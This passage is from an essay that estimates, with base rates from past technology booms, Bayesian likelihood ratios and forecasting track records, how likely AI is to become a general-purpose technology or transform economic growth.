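Nobody has measured such a ratio for past booms, and the base rate is also uncertain, so the table shows a range of values for both. The base rate from the trial list is 6% under the strictest definition, 26% under the usual definition, and 45% without correcting for missing failures.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 20 |
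|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 24% | 56% |
| 12% | 21% | 40% | 73% |
| 26% | 41% | 64% | 88% |
| 45% | 62% | 80% | 94% |

With a ratio of 2, AI is either unlikely or likely to become a general-purpose technology, depending on the base rate chosen. With a ratio of 20, it is more likely than not to become one in every row. Arguments about plank roads and pagers therefore matter mainly to people who lack strong evidence about AI itself.

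The second probability is much harder to estimate from history. None of the five general-purpose technologies on the trial list counts as a growth transformation, which gives a 95% range of 0% to 38% under the beta-binomial method. Multiplying that by a 40% chance that AI becomes a general-purpose technology gives a chance of transformative AI between almost nothing and about 15%. The evidence is weaker than this range suggests, because only two of the five, railways and automobiles, have had the century that steam needed.

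Surveying economists does not settle how much AI would raise growth. Schubert describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists imagined that by 2030 AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership, and do nearly all physical tasks. They still expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. Schubert suspects that they had not fully absorbed the scenario. Kevin Kuruc replied that he thought the sample consisted of economists who work on AI, and that 3.5% might be twice the growth rate without AI. Doubling growth would be a very large effect by ordinary standards, but smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution, which raised long-run growth many times over.

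The 40-year deadline is a problem for the third probability, because a technology that spread to most industries in year 5 counts the same as one that did so in year 38. A ten-year deadline gives some information about timing. Of the five general-purpose technologies on the looser list of 11 booms, probably only the internet spread to most industries that quickly. With the same correction for missing failures, this lowers the base rate from 26% to about 5%. People who expect AI to transform the economy by the early 2030s are predicting that it will be both more important and faster than nearly all of its predecessors.

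### Counting growth only once

The base rate already takes AI's extraordinary revenue growth into account, because AI and every other boom on the list were selected for fast growth. Multiplying the base rate by a further likelihood ratio for that growth would count the same evidence twice.

The invented history of 180 technologies from the lists of forecasts shows how large the error can be. Twelve of them had revenue booms, and 3 of the 12 became general-purpose technologies. Assume that none of the other 168 did. An analyst can get from this history to a probability in two correct ways:

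- Start with the booms. Three of 12 succeeded, which is 25%.
- Start with all 180 technologies, where the odds of success are 3 to 177. All 3 successes had a boom, but only 9 of the 177 failures did, so a boom has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (9/177), or 19.7. The odds become 1 to 3, which is again 25%.

An analyst who starts with the 25% and then applies the ratio of 19.7 gets 87%, having used the same fact twice.

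AI revenue has grown far faster than the entry rule requires. This should raise AI's probability of becoming a general-purpose technology if faster booms have succeeded more often than slower ones. Eight or eleven booms are too few to show whether they have, and Moderna's sales collapsed after growing faster than almost any other company's.

Later growth is also new evidence, which is why You and Bye watch each quarter's revenue. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy within a decade. They think revenue has a 60% chance of tripling next year if AI will do this, and a 20% chance if it won't. A tripling would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise the 10% to 25%. If revenue did not triple, the ratio would be 40/80, or 0.5, and the 10% would fall to about 5%. Anyone who treats fast growth as evidence for transformative AI must also treat slow growth as evidence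 against it, including OpenAI's reported stagnation since September.

A second tripling would add less evidence than the first, because a product that is spreading quickly this year will probably still be spreading next year, whether or not it goes on to transform anything. Similarly, wide use across industries and follow-on inventions in those industries might each have a likelihood ratio of 5, but their combined ratio would be less than 25 because they tend to arrive together.

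### Whether AI belongs with past booms

All of this assumes that past booms are a fair comparison. AI's revenue growth is at or beyond the upper end of the data in both size and speed. Josh You argues that this growth has already ruled out language models being just another advance on the scale of smartphones or the internet, unless a catastrophe or global ban intervenes.

Earlier booms also looked unique to people at the time. Newspaper readers in Cleveland correctly thought electric light was inevitable, but the enthusiast who ranked plank roads with canals and railways in 1851 was just as sure. Almost every boom is the largest or fastest of its kind in some respect. A reason for setting the base rate aside should be one that would have helped predict which earlier booms would succeed, and it isn't clear that record growth would have.

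A better reason to doubt the base rate is that AI might automate invention. Railways made it easier for engineers to get to work, but people still had to do the engineering. If AI systems can do the research that improves AI, and later research in other fields, past delays and growth rates may be a poor guide to AI timelines.

There is now some evidence of this within AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the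 most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of superhuman AI researchers before 2029.

Even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They reasonably conclude that things are moving faster than they thought, but a surprise that large is also a reason to trust the model less, including its forecasts of what comes next.

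In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but thinks people are reading too much into them. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt that this automation will lead to AI that is better than experts at everything, because that may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report doesn't address that question. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the speed-up came from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments.

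Erdil had made a similar objection in 2025. Researchers need computing power and data as well as ideas, so a huge number of automated researchers might soon lack the resources to run more experiments. He gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for several months without a large increase in computing power. He found it much more plausible that broad automation would eventually speed up the whole economy, since a faster-growing economy could also build more chips. In that case AI would have to spread through most industries before growth rose sharply, and the record of how earlier technologies spread would still be relevant.

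This kind of feedback also has some precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, although people still had to do most of the work. A technology that needed hardly any human help to improve itself would be new, so past booms can't show what would happen.

Someone who is unsure whether past booms are a fair comparison for AI can make an estimate for each case and weight it by how likely they think that case is. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that the comparison is fair, in which case they would use the base rate of 26%, and a 30% chance that AI is fundamentally different, in which case they would put its chance of becoming a general-purpose technology at 80%. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 80%, or about 42%. The 80% has no historical support, but writing it down lets other people see how much the final answer depends on it.

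### How cautious forecasts have done

Base rates usually favour caution, but cautious forecasts of AI have recently done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

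| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Leading AI company's run rate, the *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

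One of Todd's revenue forecasts looks too high. His median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $131 billion at the end of November.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were somewhat too low for a test of simple computer use (60%, against an actual 72.6%) and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These forecasts covered only 2025, while many of Todd's examples ran to the end of 2026 or beyond, which gave the errors more time to grow.

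The misses in Todd's list are also less independent than they look, and are closer to one large error than to a dozen small ones. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and that his own forecasts often fell midway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so forecasts of many different tests turned out too low for the same reason.

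The cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. Economic effects are closer than test scores to what the base rate measures. Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon stop improving, but they are much weaker evidence that it will spread through most industries faster than electricity or computers did.

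### Counting years of research instead of booms

Another way to use historical rates doesn't involve revenue. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on "semi-informative priors" for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. He asked how likely researchers would be to succeed in the coming years, given little more than the fact that they had been trying since 1956 without success. He deliberately ignored how capable AI had become.

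In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. Davidson rejected the 50% chance that Laplace's rule gives the first attempt. He looked at how often other ambitious research efforts had succeeded and chose about 1 in 300 as his central value. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next *k* years is then

*k* ÷ (299 + *n* + *k*).

With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance by the end of 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule gives 20%. Davidson also tried versions in which more researchers or more computing power count as more attempts, which give higher probabilities because both have grown quickly. His overall central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

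The method ignores what AI can do, which makes it hard to bias with enthusiasm but is now a very serious drawback. If AI has still not met Davidson's standard at the end of 2026, the calendar version gives a chance of 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, for the ten years that remain. The estimate has fallen during six years of rapid progress because the formula takes into account only that nobody has succeeded yet.

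Because Davidson did not choose his cases by revenue growth, an analyst who starts from his estimate can count all of AI's revenue growth as evidence without double-counting. If such growth were five times as likely in a world where general AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, his 8% estimate would rise to about 30%. The analyst could not then update on better test scores as if they were independent evidence, because AI companies earned much of the revenue by making models that score higher.
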